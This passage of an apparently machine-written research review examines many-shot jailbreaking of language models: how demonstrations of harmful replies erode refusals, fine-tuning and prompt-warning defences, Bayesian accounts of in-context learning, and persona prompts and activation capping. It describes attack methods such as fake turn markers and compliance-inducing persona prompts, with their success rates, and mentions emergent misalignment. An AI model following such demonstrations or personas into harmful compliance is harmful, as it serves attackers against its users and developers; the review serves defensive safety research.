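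The judged rates don't distinguish a change in slope from a change in intercept, because a model with a high enough intercept would pass a test that stops at 48 demonstrations even if its slope had not changed. Even without extra training, made-up markers prevented nearly all harmful replies to the three collections of harmful requests.

Ackerman and Panickssery also estimated how many demonstrations it would take to overcome the protection. For requests from the training source, they estimated that harmful replies begin to appear at an NLL of about 1.0. If the fine-tuned model's line continued at the same slope, it would reach that level at about 2^8, or 256, demonstrations (roughly 32,000 tokens). Training had therefore reduced the slope on these requests but not to zero, since a flat line would never reach 1.0.

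They gave the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, so their estimate for 256 demonstrations was an extrapolation. But researchers could test it directly, since Chen and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct prompts with 256 demonstrations, and Kim and colleagues used prompts of up to 128,000 tokens on Llama 3.1 models.

### Whether the model still learned from examples

To check whether fine-tuning had also weakened useful in-context learning, Ackerman and Panickssery used a task with no instructions. The prompt showed up to 64 strings of ones and zeros, each followed by the words "odd" and "even" in the matching order, and the model had to do the same for a new string. The fine-tuned model did this as well as the original.

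This is a fairly narrow test. The training data included number-sequence puzzles, and labelling digits has little to do with how an assistant speaks. A more informative test would show the model many examples of a harmless change in manner, such as very short answers, and check whether it still adopts that style.

The other checks were mostly encouraging. On a test of 200 requests that a model should refuse and 200 harmless ones that look suspicious, the fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than the original did and at least as many of the harmful ones. It scored 7.73 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and the original scored 7.85, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In long harmless conversations, however, both judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one. Ackerman and Panickssery noticed that the fine-tuned model gave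 fewer explanations and lists, and suspect that more varied training conversations would fix this.

### Why the results might differ

Neither team tried the other's training method on its own model, so several explanations remain possible. Ackerman and Panickssery think the examples with made-up markers made the difference. They report that without these examples, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. A model that sees the attack in only one layout may learn to resist it only in that layout, while varied layouts may teach it the more general rule that an assistant's words inside a user's message are not its own.

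In another experiment that fits this idea, they trained the model to predict the invented assistant's harmful replies, hoping it would distinguish more sharply between that character and itself. The slopes became much flatter, but they abandoned the method because the model might have been learning the harmful behaviour as well. Establishing whether made-up markers explain the disagreement would require adding them to Anthropic's training data and repeating its experiment.

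#### The number of demonstrations in training

Anthropic trained on up to 10 demonstrations and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on 8 or more and never tested on more than their training maximum. Perhaps fine-tuning flattens the curve only over the range of demonstration counts used in training.

Anthropic's results are hard to explain this way. On a logarithmic axis, the distance from 1 to 10 demonstrations is about two-thirds of the distance from 1 to 30. If training had flattened the curve up to 10, the slope fitted to the whole range should have fallen noticeably, but Anthropic reported almost no change.

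Research on another attack also suggests that training can protect a model against attacks longer than those it was trained on. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) studied attacks that append an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request. Its main theoretical result is that a model can learn to resist strings of length M by training on strings of length proportional to √M, and it also reports tests on five language models. But an optimised string is very different from a series of demonstrations, and Ackerman and Panickssery's results do not show what happens beyond 65 demonstrations.

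#### The model and the data

The models differed in size, developer and earlier training. Anthropic used models from the Claude 2.0 family, in which larger models had steeper slopes, while Ackerman and Panickssery used one model with 8 billion parameters. A small model may be easier to protect because it is less able to learn from demonstrations.

Model size probably explains one part of the disagreement. Made-up markers flattened Llama's slope even before the extra training, whereas changing the markers did not affect Claude 2.0's slope. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect this was partly because Llama failed to work out who was speaking. Anthropic had examined a model's internal activity as it read conversations with unrelated words as markers. Over the first few exchanges, the activity at those words came to resemble the activity at the real user and assistant markers. Removing the usual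 markers does little to protect a model that can adapt in this way.

The harmful content is less likely to explain the insult results, since both teams used Anthropic's insults. But the training sets still differed in layout, number of demonstrations and the harmless conversations mixed in. The two papers' results are not enough to separate the effects of these differences.

#### How the teams measured the curve

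Anthropic summed the NLL over the tokens in a reply, while Ackerman and Panickssery averaged it. If every reply had the same length, averaging would lower the intercept and leave the slope unchanged. When lengths differ, averaging gives short replies more weight than summing does, which can change the slope if the model learns to produce short and long replies at different rates.

Averaging may therefore make slopes hard to compare between the two papers. It is unlikely to explain why Llama's slope became flatter, because Ackerman and Panickssery measured the model the same way before and after training. Averaging could explain the change only if training had affected short and long replies very differently.

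They also fitted straight lines, which cannot distinguish a smaller α from a higher floor. On logarithmic axes, the steepness of a power law with a floor K is α(1 − K/NLL) at any point. A curve with an α of 0.5 is therefore as steep as a floorless curve with an α of 0.25 wherever the floor makes up half the NLL. This matters less for security, since Anthropic regards either change as an effective solution.

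A bigger problem is that a short test may end before the curve becomes steep, if Anthropic's bounded law holds. Suppose that C is 4, α is 0.5, the floor is zero, and fine-tuning only raises n_c, the constant that sets where the curve steepens, from 2 to 200. After 48 demonstrations, the original model's NLL is 0.8 and the fine-tuned model's is still 3.6. The fine-tuned model reaches 0.8 after 4,800 demonstrations. Fine-tuning would have made the same effect take 100 times as many demonstrations without changing α, much as a higher intercept does.

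Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the NLL might start to fall faster in longer prompts, but they consider this less likely because Anthropic saw no change in slope with hundreds of demonstrations. That is weak evidence, since Anthropic's long tests used models without Ackerman and Panickssery's training. But short tests cannot explain the disagreement by themselves, because Anthropic's tests after many-shot training were even shorter and still showed the slope.

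Ackerman and Panickssery's result shows that fine-tuning can do more than raise the intercept, at least in one small model and over the first 48 demonstrations. It is still uncertain whether the change lasts in longer prompts or occurs in larger models.

### Other fine-tuning defences

Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two newer fine-tuning methods designed to defend against multi-turn attacks. MTSA uses reinforcement learning, and MUSE trains on pairs of better and worse replies. MTSA reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 63.5 to 28 per cent, and MUSE reduced it to 25 per cent. On Qwen2.5 7B, the rate fell from 39.5 per cent to 16.5 per cent with MTSA and 14.5 per cent with MUSE.

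These are success rates at a single prompt length, so they can't show whether the slope changed. A higher intercept alone could produce the same reductions. MUSE also made Llama refuse harmless requests more often, from 9 to 28 per cent of the time on one test, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery's training had reduced unnecessary refusals on a different test.

### Defences in the prompt

Anthropic also tested two defences that do not change the model's weights. The first placed 20 harmful questions, each followed by a refusal, before the many-shot prompt. With 205 harmful demonstrations, this reduced the attack's success rate against Claude 2.0 only from 61 to 54 per cent. The second placed a short warning before the prompt and another after it, and reduced the rate to 2 per cent. The warnings also worked consistently on shorter prompts.

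Anthropic's paper is inconsistent about which requests these figures cover. The main text attributes them to the deception category, but an appendix describes 256 questions from all four categories of malicious use. The appendix is probably right, because in Anthropic's main results the success rate with 205 demonstrations averaged 59 per cent across the four categories, much closer to 61 than the 73 per cent for deception.

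Context can therefore restore a disposition as well as override it. After 205 harmful demonstrations, Claude 2.0 could still recognise requests that it should refuse, and a few sentences were enough to make it refuse them. The power law describes what happens when little else in the prompt counters the harmful demonstrations, not a permanent loss of the disposition to refuse.

The refusals may have done so little because harmful demonstrations outnumbered them ten to one, or because they came so early. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that position mattered more. Ten examples of safe behaviour reduced the attack's success rate against Llama only to 55 per cent, while a single refusal after the final request reduced it much further. Part of Anthropic's warning also came at the end, but it was an explicit instruction too, so its position may not be the only reason it worked.

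The single refusal also worked in longer prompts. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of harmful demonstrations from 32 to 256, the attack's success rate never rose above 4.2 per cent on any of the four models they tested. On Llama, adding the refusal raised the share of harmless requests that the model turned down only from 9 to 9.2 per cent on one test and from 8 to 8.4 per cent on another. Anthropic did not test whether its warning made Claude 2.0 less helpful.

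## Why might training change the starting point but not the rate?

In Anthropic's experiments, fine-tuning made harmful replies less likely at the start, but demonstrations still took effect at about the same rate. One explanation is that the model works like a Bayesian reasoner, starting with a belief about who is speaking and updating it with each demonstration. On this view, fine-tuning changed the initial belief but not how strongly each demonstration counted as evidence.

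### Demonstrations as evidence about the speaker

A pretrained model's predictions depend on what kind of writer the text suggests. Suppose there are only two possibilities, a polite assistant and a rude one. The prior is the probability, before any demonstrations, that the writer is rude, and the posterior is the updated probability after them. This account describes the model's predictions and doesn't require the network to contain an explicit list of writers.

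By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each speaker is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability that this speaker would produce the demonstrations. Dividing the result for the rude speaker by the result for the polite one gives:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(demonstrations, if rude) / P(demonstrations, if polite)

If the demonstrations are independent once the speaker is fixed, the last ratio is a product of one ratio for each demonstration. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If every demonstration is equally informative, the sum is simply n times the evidence from one of them:

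log posterior odds = log prior odds + n × evidence per demonstration

Evidence measured with natural logarithms is in units called nats. If a demonstration provides 0.5 nats of evidence for the rude speaker, that speaker is about 1.65 times as likely as the polite one to produce it.

A prior of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to log odds of about −6.9. If each demonstration adds 0.5 nats, the odds become even after about 14 demonstrations. A prior of 1 in 1,000,000 corresponds to log odds of about −13.8 and requires about 28. So if training makes the rude speaker a thousand times less likely, an attacker needs only about 14 more demonstrations.

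The table gives the posterior probability of the rude speaker, in per cent. The last row uses the same prior as the first, but each demonstration carries half as much evidence.

| Prior | Nats per demonstration | 10 | 14 | 20 | 28 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 13 | 52 | 96 | 99.9 | over 99.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2 | 55 | 99.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 52 | 96 |

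An assistant reaches even odds of rudeness at 28 demonstrations whether training lowers the prior or halves the evidence from each demonstration, but the switch is more abrupt when the prior is low. A developer who tested the low-prior assistant with 20 demonstrations would see almost no rudeness, but 20 more would make it rude nearly every time.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* uses the same sum and calls the initial log odds in favour of safe behaviour the "alignment prior". Harmless demonstrations in a mixed prompt count as evidence for the safe mode, so at a fixed length the posterior depends on the share of demonstrations that are harmful. This fits the paper's experimental results.

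### What training could change

Training could change the prior, the evidence per demonstration, or whether the model can produce the behaviour at all.

Ordinary post-training might mostly change the prior because it rewards polite replies in conversations that rarely include a long run of rude exchanges. A model can fit such data by starting with a very high probability that the speaker is polite, without changing what it learned in pretraining about how rude people write. That knowledge remains useful for writing fiction or recognising abuse.

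The evidence from each demonstration is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of a rude exchange if the assistant is rude divided by its probability if the assistant is polite. Training would shrink that evidence if it raised the second probability. Suppose a model learns that polite assistants often receive messages containing invented rude dialogues. If such dialogues are equally likely with either kind of assistant, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero, and no number of demonstrations will change the odds. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning may have worked this way, since it taught a model to reply politely after rude dialogues in several layouts. But Anthropic also trained on many-shot prompts with harmless final replies, and the rate hardly changed. This account explains how training could change the rate, but not why only one of the two attempts did.

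The third possibility is that the model seldom or never writes a particular reply, even when it is certain that the speaker is rude. If the rude speaker gives that reply only 2 per cent of the time, the reply's NLL cannot fall below 3.9, however many demonstrations the prompt contains. This limit corresponds to the floor in Anthropic's law. A model that never learned some dangerous procedure would have a high floor for a correct description of it, unless the demonstrations supplied the missing information.

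### When a low prior is not enough

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain premises, a low prior cannot guarantee good behaviour. They score each sentence on a given behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and judge a model by the average score of the next sentence it writes.

The first premise is that the model's distribution over whole texts is a mixture of a bad component with weight w > 0 and a good component with weight 1 − w. The weight w is the prior from the earlier example. This premise is easy to satisfy by itself, because we can describe a model trained on many sources as a mixture of those sources and then sort them into two groups.

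The second premise, which is much stronger, is that the bad component stays bad under every prompt. Its average score must never rise above some fixed negative level, even if the prompt asks for good behaviour.

The third premise is that the two components remain distinguishable. In text sampled from the bad component, each new sentence must add more than β nats of evidence on average, no matter how much text came before it.

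Given these premises, some prompt brings the model's average score to within any chosen margin ε of the bad component's level. The prompt needs a length, in sentences, of

(1/β) × (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The proof uses the same sum as before. Texts of n sentences sampled from the bad component provide more than βn nats on average, so at least one must provide that much. With β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 21 sentences if w is 1 in 1,000 and 35 if it is 1 in 1,000,000, again a difference of 14.

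Some common safeguards increase the length of prompt needed, but a long enough prompt still overcomes them. Under a few further assumptions, a system prompt that encourages good behaviour increases the number of sentences needed by an amount roughly proportional to its own length. In a conversation, the model's good replies also count as evidence for the good component, so the user must write more to outweigh them. Sampling m replies and keeping the best one adds only (log m)/β sentences to the prompt needed.

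If w is exactly zero, log(1/w) is infinite and the theorem no longer applies. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so no prompt could bring that component back. The model could still be unsafe, because the theorem does not require the good component to behave well under every prompt, and demonstrations might teach a pattern that belonged to neither component.

A model can have a small chance of writing a rude sentence without having a component that stays rude whatever the prompt. So the fact that language models give every possible token some probability does not prove that w can never be zero. The theorem's relevance to a real model therefore depends heavily on the second premise, which nobody can check for every prompt.

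Wolf and colleagues tested the account on Llama 2 13B Chat. They couldn't extract a bad component from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy on statements that displayed an unwanted behaviour and used the copy as a stand-in. The chat model's predictions converged on the copy's as it was given longer prompts sampled from the copy. They estimated from the early part of the curve that the switch should come after about three sentences, which was close to what they observed.

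The estimated β was about five times smaller for the pretrained version of the model than for the chat version. Post-training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinctive, since a rude remark is more informative if polite speakers almost never make one. Each demonstration of bad behaviour would then shift the model further towards it. If training lowered the prior probability of bad behaviour from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 but doubled the evidence per demonstration from 0.5 to 1 nat, the model would still reach even odds after about 14 demonstrations.

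Wolf and colleagues present this as a conjecture, and their comparison is not a clean test of it. The chat model's prompts separated sentences with the markers that divide turns in a conversation, while the pretrained model's prompts used line breaks. In another experiment, the chat model kept behaving well when its prompts used line breaks. The difference in β could therefore reflect the layout as well as the training.

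### Fitting the account to measured curves

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the account into a formula that researchers can fit to data. With two hypotheses, the probability of the next reply after n demonstrations is:

(ρ₁ p₁^(kn+1) + ρ₂ p₂^(kn+1)) / (ρ₁ p₁^(kn) + ρ₂ p₂^(kn))

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the priors of the rude and polite speakers, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each would give a rude reply. The fraction is an average of p₁ and p₂, weighted by how well each speaker explains the demonstrations so far. The constant k is an efficiency that allows for demonstrations of differing length and informativeness. Each demonstration adds k log(p₁/p₂) of evidence. As n grows, the probability of a rude reply approaches p₁. The formula therefore has separate terms for the starting point, the rate and the limit.

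The researchers first tested the Bayesian formula on small models trained on artificial text drawn equally from five statistical sources. The fitted priors came out roughly equal, as they should. When the researchers fitted whole curves, the formula did about as well as Anthropic's power law, with typical errors of 2.8 and 2.7 per cent of the average probability respectively. It did better than the power law when they fitted only the first 5 per cent of each curve and predicted the rest, with an error of 4.9 per cent against 6.2 for the ordinary power law and 11.4 for the bounded version. But the ordinary power law predicted better in the three largest models when they fitted the first 10 per cent.

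The Bayesian formula did not clearly fit real models better than the alternatives either. Across seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, its average error was 16.3 per cent, against 16.8 for the power law, 16.4 for the bounded law and 16.0 for a logistic curve. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. The formula was also least accurate for harmful requests, where safety researchers need it most. On Llama 3.1 8B, its error was about 19 per cent for these requests and 2 per cent for personality questions.

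#### Suppressing a behaviour and recalling it

For a more controlled test of what fine-tuning changes, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned the small artificial models on text from one of the five sources, then tried to bring back the suppressed patterns with demonstrations from the other four. Modest fine-tuning changed the fitted prior strongly but left the models' knowledge of the other sources largely intact, so demonstrations could recover those patterns. With more fine-tuning, that knowledge deteriorated too. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the prior shifted to the source they were fine-tuned on.

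They repeated the test with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference alignment that also trains on rejected text. This changed the model's knowledge of every source, including the favoured one, and all the formulas fitted less well. At least in small models, then, training can change more than the prior if there is enough of it or it acts directly on the unwanted text.

#### Llama before and after instruction tuning

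Arora and colleagues then compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests from HarmBench, two harmless benchmarks, and yes/no questions about three personality traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). For the harmful requests, they measured the probability of a fixed opening phrase from a compliant answer.

Instruction tuning lowered the fitted prior for all four unsafe behaviours, but the posterior still approached certainty as the number of demonstrations grew. Arora and colleagues conclude that alignment reduced the prior probability of harmful behaviour but not the model's ability to learn it from demonstrations. They suggest that instruction tuning may change only the prior because developers use too little computing power for it relative to pretraining.

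The fitted constants in the paper's appendix show that the prior was not the only constant that changed. On the personality questions, the efficiency k fell by 58 to 76 per cent after instruction tuning, and the limiting probability of the matching answer rose from around 0.6 to nearly 1. On the harmful requests, k more than doubled, from 0.015 to 0.035, and the limiting probability fell from 0.85 to 0.39. A change in k alone does not show that the evidence per demonstration changed, because that evidence also depends on how likely the polite speaker is to give the same reply.

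The lower ceiling on compliance with harmful requests corresponds to a rise in the NLL floor from 0.17 to 0.94. This is in principle the kind of protection Anthropic was looking for, but 39 per cent is still a high rate, and the instruction-tuned model might also have complied in replies that opened with a different phrase. The comparison gives good evidence that instruction tuning lowered the prior, but weaker evidence that it changed nothing else.

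### Evidence that accumulates more slowly

In the simple account, two hundred demonstrations provide two hundred times as much evidence as one. Measured curves usually fall more slowly than that. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, assume instead that the total evidence grows in proportion to n^(1−α):

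log posterior odds = b + s n^(1−α)

The constant b is the log prior odds, and s sets the scale of the evidence. If the nth demonstration contributes evidence proportional to n^(−α), the total after n demonstrations is roughly proportional to n^(1−α), which gives the exponent. This discount on later demonstrations comes from the measured curves, not from Bayes' rule. It may still be reasonable, because similar demonstrations, perhaps from a single author, contain less information than the same number of independent ones.

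A low prior gives more protection when evidence accumulates more slowly. Suppose that α is 0.5 and that 14 demonstrations are enough to overcome a prior of 1 in 1,000. A prior of 1 in 1,000,000 would then take about 56 demonstrations, twice the 28 needed at a constant rate. However, the total evidence still grows without limit as long as α is less than 1, so a long enough prompt would overcome any prior above zero. Wolf and colleagues show that their theorem still holds under the same change but requires longer prompts.

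The conclusion would change if the evidence from each further demonstration shrank much faster, for instance in proportion to 1/n². The total evidence would then approach a limit, and if the model's prior were low enough, no prompt would be long enough to overcome it.

#### Changing the prior directly

Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula with yes/no questions about five character traits and up to 128 demonstrations, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. To vary the prior separately from the demonstrations, they used activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activity as it processes the prompt. They obtained the vector by comparing the model's activity for answers that matched a trait with its activity for those that did not.

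Steering the model towards a trait reduced the number of demonstrations needed to elicit it, and steering away increased that number. In the formula, steering adds a constant to b and leaves s and α unchanged. The researchers fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's answers at others. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98. They also predicted how many demonstrations it would take before the model favoured the trait, with a correlation of 0.97.

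Results were similar for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama model adopted the traits after only a few demonstrations, another sign that larger models learn faster from the prompt. The formula also worked on a task with swapped sentiment labels, which took substantially more demonstrations than the character traits.

These experiments show that an intervention can move the starting point and leave the rate almost unchanged, as the Bayesian account requires, but they do not show that fine-tuning acts in the same way. The high correlations concern new steering strengths, not longer prompts. The researchers fitted average behaviour, which may hide differences between questions. Very strong steering broke the pattern altogether, and the answers drifted towards chance.

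### How a lower prior can look like a flatter slope

A change in the prior does not always appear as a change in intercept on Anthropic's charts. To see why, suppose that the probability of a rude reply equals the posterior probability of the rude speaker, as Bigelow and colleagues assume for their yes/no answers, and that each demonstration again contributes a constant 0.5 nats.

With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the NLL of the rude reply falls from 6.4 after one demonstration to 2.0 after ten. With a prior of 1 in 1,000,000, it falls from 13.3 to 8.8. On logarithmic axes, straight lines through these points have slopes of 0.50 and 0.18. A researcher who fitted a power law would conclude that training had greatly flattened the curve, even though each demonstration provided the same amount of evidence in both cases.

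This happens because each early demonstration lowers the NLL by roughly 0.5, whatever the prior. Logarithmic axes show proportional changes, so a drop of 0.5 looks smaller from an NLL of 13 than from an NLL of 6.

The difference appears in longer prompts. The figures below, again invented, are the NLL of the rude reply averaged over many questions. The evidence per demonstration varies across questions, following an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5 nats.

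| Prior | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.4 | 3.3 | 0.48 | 0.051 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.3 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 0.19 |

Between 1 and 10 demonstrations, the first curve has a slope of 0.30 and the second has a slope of 0.16. Between 100 and 1,000, the slopes are 0.98 and 0.96, but the second curve stays almost four times as high. The same change of prior therefore looks like a flatter slope in a short test and a higher intercept in a long one.

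Ackerman and Panickssery stopped at 48 demonstrations, so a much lower prior could explain part of the flattening they found. It would less easily explain the cases where the slope disappeared, unless the prior had become extremely small. Anthropic's results are also hard to explain this way, because a lower prior might have been expected to flatten the curve in its even shorter tests, and the curve did not flatten.

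For yes/no questions, researchers could separate the two explanations by plotting the log odds of the harmful answer, instead of the log of its NLL, against the number of demonstrations or against n^(1−α). A change in the prior would shift the whole line up or down, and a change in the evidence would change its slope. The same test could help show whether alignment pretraining changes anything besides the prior.

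### Whether models are really Bayesian

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models satisfy the martingale property, which Bayesian predictions must have when the order of the data carries no information. Suppose a Bayesian reasoner predicts a 10 per cent chance that the next reply will be rude. If it generates that reply from its own prediction, adds it to the context and predicts again, the new prediction may be higher or lower, but it should still average 10 per cent. In three experiments, language models violated this property. Their uncertainty also failed to shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. Falck and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian is false.

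A strict version of the account also implies that the order of demonstrations in a many-shot prompt should not matter, because their evidence is simply added together. But Chen and colleagues found that a single refusal had little effect at the start of a prompt and a large effect at the end. A Bayesian reasoner who expected speakers to change their manner would give more weight to recent exchanges, which would help explain the effect of position. However, the oldest demonstrations would then gradually lose their influence, and adding more demonstrations might not increase the total evidence without limit.

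A choice between two speakers also does not easily account for the effect of the short warnings in Anthropic's tests. At 0.5 nats each, 205 harmful demonstrations provide about 100 nats of evidence, and a few sentences seem unlikely to provide nearly as much in the other direction. The warnings more likely changed what the model treated as its task, which the two-speaker explanation leaves out. Kim and colleagues found that harmless filler could increase compliance, which is also hard to explain as evidence for a harmful speaker.

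Bigelow and colleagues' results suggest that a model can break the rules of Bayesian reasoning and still approximately follow the formula on average. The account therefore predicts how a typical curve moves when the prior changes more reliably than it predicts what a particular prompt will do. Its simplest form works best for short answers about character traits, where two hypotheses cover most of what the model might say. It fits much less well for refusals of harmful requests, which involve longer replies and more ways to comply or decline.

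## How does a persona prompt displace the assistant's character?

In the Bayesian account, a model infers who is speaking from demonstrations, whereas a persona prompt specifies the speaker directly. The model's behavior then depends on the characters it learned in pretraining and on how strongly post-training made it favor the assistant character.

### The assistant as one character among many

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues applies the same reasoning to training. Pretraining teaches a model a distribution over characters, including many possible helpful, rude and manipulative versions of the assistant. Each post-training example then counts as evidence for the versions that would have given the desired reply, making them more likely. The model still has a distribution after post-training, so the text in the context window can shift it further. On this view, a many-shot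 prompt supplies overwhelming evidence that the assistant complies with every request, and a persona prompt would supply similar evidence in a few sentences.

Some support for this theory comes from fine-tuning. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people, an effect they call emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips security flaws into code is more likely to be malicious in general, so the training made a malicious assistant more likely. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the broader change does not appear, because the code is then only evidence that the assistant follows instructions.

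In another experiment, closer to a persona prompt, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without any examples of its replies. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. A name in the prompt was enough to produce behaviour that the training data had described but not demonstrated, so what a persona prompt can elicit depends partly on how the training data describes that character.

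### How much of the behaviour belongs to the character?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is and describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is like a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the assistant as a mask and pursues its own goals. The "router" view falls between these and holds that post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing characters. This mechanism could keep users engaged by switching between characters, even if no character had that goal. Another character may also play the assistant, as an actor would, or an implied author may write a story that leads the assistant astray.

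If good behaviour belongs only to the assistant character, a persona prompt that replaces the assistant could remove it. If post-training also changed the other characters or the model as a whole, some of that behaviour should remain.

Some of the assistant's character apparently persists when the model writes as someone else. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless task and a seriously harmful one. It gave the outcome that led to the harmless task a probability of 88 per cent and the other outcome 1 per cent, while its base model typically gave the two about equal probabilities. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes. They also cite research that found a small number of internal features specific to post-trained models, many of them related to behaviours such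 as refusal.

Marks and colleagues do not think these observations settle the question. They expect that much more post-training could make models less like collections of characters, although they did not notice the theory becoming less useful in 2025, when post-training grew substantially. The theory is also hard to refute. Some meaningless strings of text make models comply with harmful requests, even though the strings contain no information about anyone's character. Marks and colleagues treat these cases as bugs that spoil the model's portrayal of the assistant, and one could explain away many other failures in the same way.

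### Measuring distance from the assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant's position among other characters inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model to play 275 roles, using five descriptions of each role and 240 questions. They then averaged the model's internal activity over its in-character replies to get a vector for each role.

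In all three models, these vectors varied mainly along a line from professional roles, such as consultant and evaluator, to fantastical ones, such as ghost and bard. The models' ordinary replies lay almost at the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to the ordinary assistant, so a model's position along it shows how much its current character resembles the assistant.

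The researchers tested whether a model's position on this axis affects its behaviour, using 1,100 combinations of a persona prompt and a harmful question. The persona prompts came from a collection other researchers had designed to make models comply. The combinations led to harmful replies 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the questions alone. Harmful replies became much less common when the researchers pushed the models' activity towards the assistant end of the axis. The models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

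A character can be far from the assistant without being harmful. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play each role for one exchange and then asked it a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the assistant's character, the more often the second reply was harmful, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Angels and demons were about equally far away, but demons gave more harmful replies. When the first reply was close to the assistant's character, harmful replies were very rare whatever the role.

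The axis seems to come largely from pretraining. Lu and colleagues extracted it from post-trained models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. Steering made the base models more likely to complete sentences about their purpose the way therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals would. Post-training may therefore have built the assistant partly from helpful human characters learned in pretraining. The experiment does not show how likely a base model is to produce those characters without steering.

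Models also drifted from the assistant's character without any persona prompt. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant's character when coding and writing, but drifted when users discussed emotional problems or asked the model about its own nature. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since its last reply. A model's current character seems to depend heavily on what the user has just said, whereas the effect of demonstrations builds up over many examples.

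### Keeping the model near its usual character

To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which applies this rule at selected layers as the model processes text:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's internal activity, v is a unit vector along the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position on that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. The rule raises any position below τ to τ and leaves other positions unchanged.

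They set the threshold τ close to the average position of ordinary assistant replies. On Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful replies to the persona prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Since at least 65 per cent of the prompts drew harmful replies before the change, at least a quarter would still have done so afterwards. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on these same tests, so the benefit could be smaller on other prompts.

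*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, had already isolated individual traits, such as "evil" and sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of a trait. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activity in two contrasting groups of examples. Developers can subtract the vector to suppress the trait, or measure activity along it to see whether the trait is strengthening. According to Marks and colleagues, the vector for "evil" breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, and these features also activate on examples of such content in pretraining text.

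Displacing the assistant's character does not seem to erase the model's ability to refuse. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), steering models towards a compliant character strongly suppressed refusals. Removing that character's direction from a narrow band of later layers in a Llama model restored refusals almost to their usual level, while removing a random direction did not. Restoring the refusal signal at early layers did not help, evidently because the active character still prevented refusals. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that a short warning restored most refusals after hundreds of harmful demonstrations.

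### How much persona prompts weaken refusals

By 2023, researchers had shown that giving ChatGPT a persona could make its replies more toxic. More recent work measures the effect of ordinary personality descriptions, which contain nothing about ignoring rules. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote a neutral baseline and 24 descriptions based on five standard personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They tested each with about 380 harmful requests and used another model, Llama Guard 3, to classify the replies as safe or unsafe.

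The table shows the average percentage of unsafe replies. In the last column, the prompt also included five harmless exchanges in which the character displayed its traits. The last two models are reasoning models, which Li and colleagues tested with fewer personas and requests.

| Model | Description only | Description and harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.6 | 2.8 |
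| Qwen3.5 9B | 25.2 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 28.9 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.5 | 14.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 23.3 | 7.3 |

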